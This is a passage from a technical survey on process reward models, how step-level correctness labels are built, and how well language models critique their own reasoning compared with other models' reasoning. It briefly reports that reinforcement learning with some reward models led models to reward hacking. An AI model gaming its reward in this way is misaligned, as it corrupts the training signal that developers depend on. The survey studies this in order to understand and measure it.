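The second sum runs over all steps j. Suppose the three steps of the pen problem have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90. With α = 1, the weights are about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41, and P is 0.75. With α = 0.2, P rises to 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.90. Every step keeps some weight, so the PRM's estimates for early steps still affect P.

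A wrong final answer raises the error probability of every step, including the correct first one. The first step's probability comes back down because similar steps also appear in solutions with right answers. The team's mathematical guarantee therefore assumes that correct beginnings do not appear almost exclusively in failed solutions.

The team trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions without the rollout labels. Their 7B PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, while the same base model scored 27.8 with Math-Shepherd's labelling method and 38.1 with the best rival method. The lead was larger with a 3B Llama model, at 37.6 against 30.9. They chose α using ProcessBench's own MATH problems, which gives their method a small advantage. On Omni-MATH, the 7B PRM scored 19.9, below two of its rivals.

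In another test, the team reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution. A PRM trained on these did nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. This shows that the method can locate errors when each solution's label is accurate. Final answers are less accurate labels, especially at olympiad level, where many solutions reach the right answer through flawed steps.

### PRMs with no outside labels

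Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the final answers too. They write a solution with a "+" or "−" after each step and read off the probability that a language model assigns to each mark. The score for "the first error is at step j" is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over the steps t before j.

Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 after the three pen steps. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. There is a 17% chance that it is at step 3, a 5% chance that it is at step 1, and an 11% chance that there is no error.

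The team scored several solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. At first, the score could become very high if every solution's error was marked in the same place, wherever the errors really were. The team added a correction and then trained a PRM to choose error locations with high joint scores.

This PRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four ProcessBench problem sets. The same base model scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately by the formula above. The gains were largest on the two olympiad sets.

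The unsupervised PRM also matched supervised ones at picking the best of eight solutions, averaging 60.1% compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the same solutions with human labels. But all ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including PRMs with ProcessBench scores of 26.6 and 73.5. The result is therefore poor evidence that the unsupervised step labels are accurate.

In reinforcement learning, a 1.5B maths model reached an average accuracy about 4 points higher when rewarded by the unsupervised PRM than when rewarded for correct answers. Training with the unsupervised PRM finished without reward hacking on both maths models tested, whereas the supervised PRM led to hacking on both. Both PRMs led to reward hacking on a general-purpose 7B model. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unsupervised PRM was more robust.

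They describe their method as a form of judging by a language model, so it shares the blind spots of judge labels.

### Steps that a program can check

Planning puzzles have exact rules, so a program can label every move. Pisano and Navigli used eleven kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They generated 14,714 problems and 984,974 labelled steps. To give each move one of five scores, they used a planner that always finds a shortest solution.

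| Type of move | Score |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid it | 0 |
| Legal, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the best plan must now return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

These labels are exact, but they combine validity with progress. Pushing a Sokoban box into the wrong corner is legal but can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the move scores 0.25. A critic asked only whether the move follows the rules should accept it. Like rollout scores, these scores depend on what can happen next, but they come from a shortest plan, so they don't depend on one model's luck or skill.

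Pisano and Navigli turned the moves into sentences and added them to existing training data. They report an average gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but the relative gains behind this average vary widely. The score of the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd rose 45%, from 30.4 to 44.0. Two PRMs trained on PRM800K gained about 4% and 5%, and the strong Qwen PRM went from 73.5 to 73.6. The planning data seem to help most when the other labels are poor.

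On a puzzle type held out of training, one of the PRM800K models rose from 25.7 to 80.7. But the steps in these puzzles come from templates and read less naturally than a model's own reasoning. A better test for a joint critic would be to have it solve the puzzles itself while the program checks its moves. Its verdicts on whether each move is legal would then have exact labels, even for moves it later takes back.

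### Translating steps into checkable form

Most reasoning, unlike a series of puzzle moves, has to be translated before a program can check it. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each step as a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, and to list the earlier claims that the step relies on.

VeryTrace turns "A third of 24 is 6" into the calculation 24/3 with a claimed result of 6. A program computes 8 and reports an error. The program also checks that no step relies on a later one, and that the trace respects any constraints written as code, such as a robot never entering a forbidden square. It can't check deductions expressed in words, so another language model receives the premises, the rule and the claim, and judges whether the claim follows. VeryTrace's verdicts are therefore partly labels from a model judge.

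If a trace violates a condition of the problem, a translator that has read the trace may leave that condition out, which makes the trace look valid. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues have a model extract the facts and constraints from the problem before any model translates the trace. This separation raised accuracy on robot planning from 88.4% to 94.7% and on the AIME 2025 contest by one problem out of 30, but it slightly lowered accuracy on puzzles about family relationships.

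With up to five rounds of checking and repair, the strongest model tested went from 25 to 27 correct answers on AIME and from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot planning. On the family puzzles, which involve little calculation, VeryTrace did no better than a simpler method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions (70.0% against 70.3%). This pattern suggests the program's checks contribute more than the language model's.

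These accuracies do not show how often VeryTrace accepts a wrong step or rejects a correct one. False rejections could be common in long traces, because a trace passes only if every check passes. If each correct step had a 1% chance of being rejected, about 26% of correct 30-step traces would fail.

### What translation loses

Ordinary mathematical writing leaves out steps that a reader can fill in, but proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, generally need those steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) used a language model to translate solutions into the proof assistant Coq. Fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed, so a failed check is very weak evidence that a solution is wrong.

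Zhou and Zhang's own system, MATH-VF, uses a looser formal language that allows gaps between statements. A language model then checks whether each conclusion follows, with help from algebra software and the logic solver Z3. They report that over 90% of statements pass both translation and checking. On ProcessBench the system averaged 74.1, below the 78.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, but its scores varied less between easy and hard problems.

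A worked example in the paper shows how an error can slip through between two exact tools. The critic has to check that x² < y whenever f(x) < 0, where

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1.

The example gives the factorisation as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), but the second factor should be x² − y − 1. Z3 then correctly confirms that x² < y whenever x² − y + 1 is negative, and the critic concludes that the claim is true. The claim is false, because at x = 0 and y = 0, f(x) is −2 but x² is not less than y. Algebra software would not normally make this factorisation mistake, so the mistake may have come from the language model operating it or from the write-up.

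Self-correction is also hard to translate. A translator might drop a remark like "Wait, is that 54?" and keep only the corrected line. The formal version would then pass because it no longer contains the error that the critic was supposed to catch.

### Lean proofs

Lean, another proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from its rules. Its acceptance is the strongest label available for a mathematical claim, but the label applies only to the formal statement of that claim. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another discards the remainder, so 25 / 3 = 8 is provable. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that a third of 25 is 8. A Lean proof of a final result may also take a different route from the informal solution, and then it doesn't show that the solution's steps are right.

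In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A result without a Lean proof should count as unlabelled rather than wrong, because correct mathematics is often hard to formalise. When there is a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript.

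The formally proved results would also be an incomplete test of a critic. If the formal statements match the claims, all of those claims are true, so an evaluator could use them to measure how often the critic accepts correct work but not how often it detects errors. Measuring detection would require false claims as well, ideally with Lean proofs that they are false.

### What a "correct" label means

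The table shows each kind of label for "7 × 8 = 54", again assuming that six of eight continuations correct the error. Planning labels apply only to puzzle moves.

| Source of the label | What it measures | Label for "7 × 8 = 54" |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Chance of eventual success | 0.75, or "correct" |
| Noise-aware filtering | Chance of success without an explicit repair | "Wrong", if the filter catches all six repairs |
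| Consensus filtering | Agreement between chance of success and a judge's opinion | None, because the solution drops out |
| Final answers alone | Whether similar steps tend to precede wrong answers | Depends on how often models repair such slips |
| Unsupervised PRM | Validity, in a language model's opinion | Probably "wrong" |
| Planning program | Legality of a move and progress towards the goal | Not applicable |
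| Translated calculation | Validity of the translation | "Wrong", if the translation is faithful |
| Lean | Validity of the formal statement | "Wrong", because Lean can prove that 7 × 8 is not 54 |

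## Critique of one's own work compared with critique of others' work

A model may be worse at spotting errors in its own reasoning than in other models' reasoning. Researchers test this by having the same model critique both its own solutions and those of other models.

### Three reasons for accepting one's own errors

Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers. Model A also judges model B's wrong answers, and model C judges both sets of answers.

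| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by A | 80% | 50% |
| Accepted by C | 40% | 30% |

Some of A's 80% is general leniency, since A also accepts B's wrong answers at a rate 20 points higher than C does. Some may be because A's errors are harder to spot. A strong model gets the easy problems right, so its wrong answers tend to be on hard ones. C's acceptance rate is 10 points higher for A's wrong answers than for B's. Adding those 10 points to A's 50% acceptance rate for B's wrong answers gives 60%.

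The other 20 points appear only when A judges its own answers. Shared blind spots could explain this, because whatever led A to a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer. But A might also favour its own writing style, so the comparison needs a further check.

If A judges only its own work, as in Xu and colleagues' main test, we have only the 80% figure and can't separate its causes. If A also judges B's work, general leniency can't explain the difference between 80% and 50%, because the same critic produced both numbers. We still need C to distinguish harder errors from shared blind spots.

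### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues compare critics by verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of the solver alone. If the solver is right with probability p, and the verifier has acceptance accuracy A and error detection rate D, then

accuracy of accepted answers = pA / (pA + (1 − p)(1 − D)).

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and detects 50% of wrong ones has a balanced F1 of 64% regardless of the solver's accuracy, but the gain from using it varies. If the solver is right 60% of the time, the verifier accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of every 100. The accepted answers are 73% right, a gain of 13 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the verifier accepts 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the gain is only 4 points.

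A verifier with these two rates swapped, accepting 50% of right answers and detecting 90% of wrong ones, has the same balanced F1 of 64% but yields much larger gains.

| Solver accuracy | Gain with A = 90%, D = 50% | Gain with A = 50%, D = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 points | 38 points |
| 60% | 13 points | 28 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 8 points |

A solver that is 60% accurate needs about three attempts to get an answer accepted by the stricter verifier, compared with about 1.4 for the lenient one. Verifier gain doesn't account for these extra attempts.

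The metric describes a system that keeps sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 solver–verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was stronger at ten attempts than at three. A strong correlation shows that the metric ranks pairs well, but the predicted gains could still be too large.

The formula's predicted gains can be far too large if the solver's accuracy varies between problems. Suppose a solver is right 99% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, for an average of 50%. With the first verifier above, the formula predicts a gain of 14 points. But even with unlimited resampling, accuracy rises by less than a point, because the solver almost never gets the hard problems right. The 14-point gain is correct only for a system that withholds rejected answers instead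 of trying again.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) had earlier used a similar measure, the generation-verification gap, which Lu and colleagues describe as the improvement from using a verifier on finished answers. The study mostly had models verify their own answers, and found that the gap grew with pre-training compute.

### Thirty-seven models as solvers and verifiers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine datasets that included Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, maths, common sense and factual knowledge. The main comparison covers the 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

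Self-verification brought the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. More accurate solvers didn't gain more from checking themselves. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers, so they were not more lenient in general.

Part of the difference in gain comes from the solvers' starting accuracy. A strong model has little room to improve when it judges its own answers, whereas many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker. As the table shows, a verifier with fixed error rates improves a 90% solver less than a 60% one, so self-verification could bring smaller gains even if the model judged its own answers as well as those of other models.

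The rise in false acceptance is better evidence, because the share of wrong answers accepted doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong. But it could still come from errors that are harder to detect. In self-verification, the writer gets stronger along with the critic, while in cross-family verification the critic gets stronger and the pool of writers stays much the same. To separate harder errors from shared blind spots, we would need to know whether critics from other families also accept more of the strong models' wrong answers. The experiment collected the verdicts needed to check this, but the published results are mostly averages for each type of verification.

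The team tested whether similar models are worse at checking each other by measuring how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and in cross-family pairs the gain also fell as similarity rose. This is consistent with shared blind spots, but similarity may partly reflect strength. Two strong models will often both write correct solutions, which tend to be alike, and the few errors they make will be hard to detect.

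### Do reasoning models use up their own checks?

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains. Reasoning models such as Qwen3 often check their work while solving, so they may already have fixed the errors they can find, leaving little for a second pass to catch. This would also explain why *Mind the Gap* found growing gains from self-verification, since it studied older models that rarely checked themselves.

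The evidence for this is the team's keyword search, which found far more self-checking in the reasoning models than in the older ones. But the two groups also differ in accuracy, training and age.

Another of the team's results does not fit this explanation well. They compared the Qwen models before and after post-training, and the gain from self-verification fell in both families. Post-trained Qwen2.5 models almost never check themselves in the way the search detects, so something else must have reduced their gain. Post-training made them better solvers, so they have less room to improve, and their remaining errors are probably harder to catch.

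Qwen3 would allow a more direct test because users can switch its thinking mode on and off. The same model could solve problems in each mode, then judge both sets of answers with thinking on. If the explanation is right, it should detect many of the errors it made with thinking off and few of those it made with thinking on. Comparing detection rates instead of gains would avoid the problem that the two modes differ in accuracy. A model from another family should judge both sets too. If its detection rate falls just as much, the errors left after thinking are harder for judges in general to detect, and the fall is not explained by Qwen3 having already caught the errors it was able to find.

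### Frontier models on each other's proofs

Pandit and colleagues ran a smaller version of this comparison on Hard2Verify. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged its own steps and those of the other two.

GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, while GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less. Claude accepted nearly every correct step from every writer but missed errors in the stronger models' work.

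Gemini and GPT-5 both had their lowest detection rates on Gemini's errors, so Gemini's difficulty detecting its own errors must be partly that they are hard to spot. Pandit and colleagues note that Gemini's result is consistent with earlier findings that models struggle to correct their own mistakes. They also conclude that GPT-5 critiques itself more reliably than Gemini does. This may be true, but GPT-5's errors may also be easier to catch than Gemini's.

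A fairer comparison would subtract the difference in how hard each model's errors are to catch. In an invented example, GPT-5 catches 85% of its own errors and 70% of Gemini's, while Gemini catches 80% of GPT-5's and 55% of its own. GPT-5's rate falls by 15 points on Gemini's errors and Gemini's falls by 25, so the effect of critiquing one's own work is about 10 points, but that figure still combines Gemini's trouble with its own errors and any trouble GPT-5 has with its own. Claude would be a poor outside critic because it misses so many of the two stronger models' errors.

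### Is judging a step easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether verifying is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model wrote correctly (its solve rate) with the share of those same steps that it judged correctly (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They see this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

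The comparison favours verification, however. A critic that accepts every step has a verification rate exactly equal to the solve rate, because it is right about the correct steps and wrong about the rest. More generally,

verification rate − solve rate = (wrong steps rejected − correct steps rejected) / all steps.

A critic's verification rate is higher than the solve rate whenever more than half of its flags are right, even if it flags very little. For example, GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but its verification rate works out to about 63%, compared with a solve rate of 58%.

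Verifying a step also differs from writing one, because a verifier chooses between two verdicts while a model writing a proof has to find a valid step among many invalid ones. Hard2Verify counts steps built on an error as wrong, so one early mistake can lower the solve rate for the rest of a proof without making verification much harder.

Verifier gain is a better measure here because a verifier gets no credit for accepting everything. By that measure, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to fill in, since checking only requires looking for repeated digits. The gains were smaller for factual questions, where a model usually needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it.

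### Wrong answers with the author hidden

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the three explanations. It tested six open vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, on medical images. The tasks included identifying the organ in a scan and locating an abnormality.

When the six models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. This could reflect leniency toward all answers, not just their own, so the team had every model judge every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

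The team then estimated how much more likely a verifier is to accept a wrong answer when it wrote that answer itself. They used a mixed-effects model, which estimates several influences on a verdict at once. The estimate accounts for some verifiers being more lenient than others, and for some models writing more convincing wrong answers. It also adjusts for each question, each answer, and how each verifier handles each question.

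The result is an odds ratio for each verifier. A verifier that accepts half of comparable wrong answers from other models would accept 70% of its own at the lowest ratio, 2.32, and 90% at the highest, 8.53. All six ratios were clearly above 1, so neither general leniency nor more convincing errors fully explain the effect.

The adjustment for each verifier on each question is important because a model's own errors are always on questions it got wrong, and it may accept any wrong answer to those questions, whoever wrote it. But the adjustment is probably incomplete, because a mixed-effects model shrinks such estimates towards zero when they are based on few verdicts, and here each verifier gave at most six per question. A stricter test would use only questions the verifier got wrong and check whether it accepts its own wrong answer more often than a different wrong answer to the same question.

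### Favouring one's own answers, right or wrong

The verifiers may simply be more likely to accept their own answers, right or wrong. To check this, Jin and colleagues built a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. On average, a verifier's acceptance rate was about 18 percentage points higher for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, and about 10 points higher for its own right answers than for other models' right answers. These effects differed by 7.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 12.0.

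Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully account for the effect. The average supports this, but the results for individual verifiers are less convincing. The difference was 26 percentage points for Gemma 4 and close to zero or negative for three of the others. When the team measured the difference with odds ratios instead, none of the six results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

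A model can favour its own answers, right or wrong, without recognising its own style. If it checks an answer by solving the question again and comparing the results, it will tend to accept whatever it answered before. This is useful when the first answer was right but harmful when it was wrong.

Another experiment supports this. The team had the models answer questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, and 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a stricter rescoring, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Hiding the earlier answer therefore does little to help the model correct its mistake.

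The team had more success with a narrower check than with having the model judge its answer directly. Suppose a model places an abnormality in the left lung on its first attempt and in the right lung on its second. The same model then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the abnormality is on. A fresh copy answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and the verdict depends on its answer. This procedure raised the average of acceptance accuracy and error detection rate from about 56% to 61%, which is still poor, since guessing gives 50%.

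All six models are fairly small, and in the models the team compared, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones. The odds ratios may therefore be quite different for written reasoning. The same design would work for written reasoning if each critic judged every writer's errors.

### The same error in another place

Hiding the author removes one difference between judging a separate answer and critiquing one's own reasoning. Another difference is that in joint generation, the model reviews a step in text it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this matters by placing the same error in different locations.

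In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one condition, the user's message includes the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. In the other, the model's own reply already begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the user's error but not its own.

The harder problems contain errors planted in grade-school solutions or taken from PRM800K. Tsui measures how often the model still reaches the right answer and defines the self-correction blind spot as

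1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

This blind spot differs from the one in the medical study because the model didn't make these errors, and it can often correct the same errors when they come from the user. The gap therefore comes from whether the error appears in the model's own output or in the user's message, and can't be explained by shared blind spots, harder errors or general leniency.

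The blind spot may not come from authorship, though. The model responds in a new turn when the error is in the user's message, but continues from where the text stops when the error is in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from that of authorship. A model that has just written an answer may be likely to stop there. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that many models could fix the error but did not start checking.

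Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply with thinking off and from 84.3% with thinking on. This supports one part of Lu and colleagues' explanation, that reasoning models can correct errors as they go, but it doesn't show that a later check finds nothing more. The size of the blind spot also varied with the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on reasoning traces, had almost no blind spot on the PRM800K errors but one of 49% on the trivial questions.

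Planted errors may also be easier for models to correct than errors they make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have fixed the errors they caught when they first made them, but didn't. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have failed to check properly even when the error came from someone else.

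### A second model or a second review?

If a model has the same blind spots when reviewing its work as when writing it, a different model should find errors that it misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author study unrelated to PRMBench, compared self-review with review by other models on a total of 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models each reviewed them in fresh sessions.

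With the same prompt, a single GPT-5.4 review had a standard (not balanced) F1 of 32.1% and a single Claude review had 28.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

Results differed more between pairs of reviews. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. Only 35 of the 85 errors the mixed pair found appeared in both reviews, so the two models were partly finding different errors.

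But GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and Song accepts that the study can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one. To do that, both models would also need to review work written by GPT-5.4.

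The measurements are also unreliable. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors in three rounds of reviews, and the headline comparison used the round with 56. The matching program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in that round were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Counting the errors found also ignores false alarms. Around 70% of each reviewer's reports didn't match a planted error, although some of them may have described real defects.

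Planted errors are a weak test of shared blind spots. Claude had to know something was wrong in order to plant it, but it might not recognise a natural error. A second model might help more with natural errors than it did here, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as Claude.

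## Whether self-critique changes the answer

To learn whether critiques help, researchers have to compare the answers before and after critique. Accurate verdicts aren't enough evidence, because a critic can judge every step correctly and still leave the answer wrong.

### Before and after a review

The simplest experiment records a model's answer, asks the model to review it, and records the answer again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (a different team from the one behind *Beyond the First Error*), describe the outcome with two numbers:

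- The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right first answer is still right after the review.
- The critique score (CS) is the chance that a wrong first answer is right after the review.

Every answer that is right after the review was either right or wrong before it, so

accuracy after = accuracy before × CL + (1 − accuracy before) × CS.

Take a CL of 0.95, a CS of 0.15 and 100 problems. A model that first gets 60 right keeps 57 of them and repairs 6 of the other 40, so it rises to 63%. A model that first gets 90 right loses 4.5 of them and repairs only 1.5 of the other 10, so it falls to 87%. Both models review equally well, but the better solver has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. Losses and repairs balance when the accuracy before the review equals

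CS / (1 − CL + CS) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this effect matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and repairs 15% of its errors must keep more than 99.2% of its correct answers to improve its accuracy. Below the break-even point, even a mediocre reviewer helps. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified step-by-step task. Reflection raises accuracy there even without a strong verifier, as long as the verifier's error rates stay within certain bounds.

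Here are four of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K, with break-even points calculated from their figures.

| Model | Before | After | CL | CS | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 48.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |

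After self-critique, Qwen2.5-72B corrected few of its errors, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo corrected three times as large a share of its errors, yet its accuracy fell. Across three datasets, accuracy rose in 24 of 33 comparisons and fell in 7, but only three of the gains exceeded three percentage points.

The wording of the review prompt has a large effect on both CL and CS. On average, a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to be confident raised its CL from 90.9% to 96.2% but lowered its CS from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that encouraged it to find errors lowered CL to 67.8% but raised CS to 48.7%.

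The results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, suggest why. Changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always corrects it, so on BoolQ CL is the acceptance accuracy and CS is the error detection rate. Adding the two and subtracting 100, as VerifierBench does, gives 15.8 for the neutral prompt and 16.9 for the error-finding prompt, so the model was barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the second prompt. It mostly rejected more of both, and the formula implies that its accuracy fell from 62.3% to about 57.5%.

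On other tasks, CS combines two skills, since the model has to doubt the wrong answer and then find the right one. A low CS doesn't show which skill is missing. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) would help, because it instructs the critic not to assume the answer is right or wrong and forbids it to write a new one. With that prompt, an evaluator could score the verdict separately from the revision.

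### An early negative result

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that the models of the time could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing an answer could lower accuracy. Other researchers reported gains from self-correction. Yang and colleagues suggest that different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Huang's team asked models to find errors in their answers, and in tests by Yang's team, that type of prompt lowered the confidence level (CL), which measures how often a model keeps an answer that was already correct.

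Many models now learn to check their work while solving a problem. In Tsui's experiment, switching on Qwen3-14B's thinking mode greatly increased its recovery from errors in its own text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested reasoning models on BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark on which earlier models had done badly at finding errors in reasoning. The reasoning models beat ordinary models of similar and larger size, and came close to the maximum score on some tasks.

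The 2023 finding is therefore no longer a good general description of what models can do. But stronger models' better error-finding doesn't guarantee that a separate review raises accuracy, because their initial accuracy is also closer to, or above, their break-even point.

### Repeated reviews

If CL and CS stay the same, a model that keeps reviewing its answers moves towards the break-even point. With the values above, the model that starts at 60% goes to 63.0%, 65.4% and 67.3%, while the model that starts at 90% goes to 87.0%, 84.6% and 82.7%. Both tend to 75%. Each review multiplies the remaining distance by CL − CS, which is 0.8 here, so after t reviews

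accuracy = limit − (CL − CS)ᵗ × (limit − starting accuracy).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this formula on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated CL and CS from a single review and used them to predict accuracy over five reviews. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. They also measured CL and CS after each review and found that both stayed nearly constant, but they show this check only for Llama3-8B. When they set that model's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, it reached the same final accuracy each time.

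Constant rates are plausible for a single question, because the model in this experiment sees only its latest answer and so can't react to earlier rounds. They are less plausible for a whole dataset. For example, a model might answer 40 of 100 questions wrongly, with a 60% chance of correcting each of 10 wrong answers at every review and no chance of correcting the other 30. On average, the first review would correct 6 of the 40 wrong answers, a CS of 15%, and the second would correct 2.4 of the remaining 34, a CS of 7%. Even if the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, its accuracy would level off at 70%, whereas the formula predicts 100%.

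Varying the starting accuracy would not reveal this problem, because each question would approach its own limit from any starting point. The five-round predictions are a better test, but they may miss a slow decline in CS. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) makes the safer assumption that the rates are constant for a given problem. *MarkovScale* (2026) reports that the rates are stable enough in practice for accurate predictions.

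None of this applies directly to joint generation, where the model sees all its earlier attempts and critiques. Yang and colleagues leave long reasoning traces to future work.

### Trying again without a critique

A wrong answer can become right because the model detected the error or because it had another try. Yang and colleagues' standard review prompt only repeats the question, so a model can get a high "critique score" without critiquing its first answer.

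Changing answers at random can raise accuracy on very hard questions. If a model gets 10% of a set of four-option questions right and then replaces every answer with a random guess, its accuracy will rise to about 25%. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that random switching may explain why accuracy rose over repeated prompts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but not on other datasets.

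An experiment on self-critique needs a plain second attempt for comparison, because a model may succeed on its second try by luck. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where an obvious answer is wrong and a little thought gives the right one. The models weren't allowed to copy existing items. Three judge models checked each question, and the original models then replaced the ones that failed. In three conditions they first wrote themselves advice, as keywords, an explanation or instructions. In the fourth, which served as the comparison, they tried again without writing advice.

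The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Trying again worked about as well as writing keywords or instructions first. Explanations did better on average, but their advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

A model working alone would make smaller gains than these, because here the judges identified which questions had failed. The model never revised valid questions, so CL was 100% by design.

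When a replacement also failed, 85.4% of the time it failed for the same reason as the original. Weatherhead and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't diagnosing their errors. But a few types of failure were so common that random draws from the same mix of failures would have matched 74.7% of the time. The observed rate is about 11 points higher than that, and the failure labels are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human raters.

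### Reflection inside a long trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it before finishing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems.

A language model read each trace line by line and listed every line containing a candidate answer. It could perform a trivial last step, such as taking the remainder of 123,456 after division by 1,000, but a program, not the model, checked whether each candidate was right. The team counted the text between two successive candidates as one reflection and classified it by whether the answer changed. A trace that proposes 18, then 16, then 16 again for the pen problem contains one corrective reflection and one confirmatory one.

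Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

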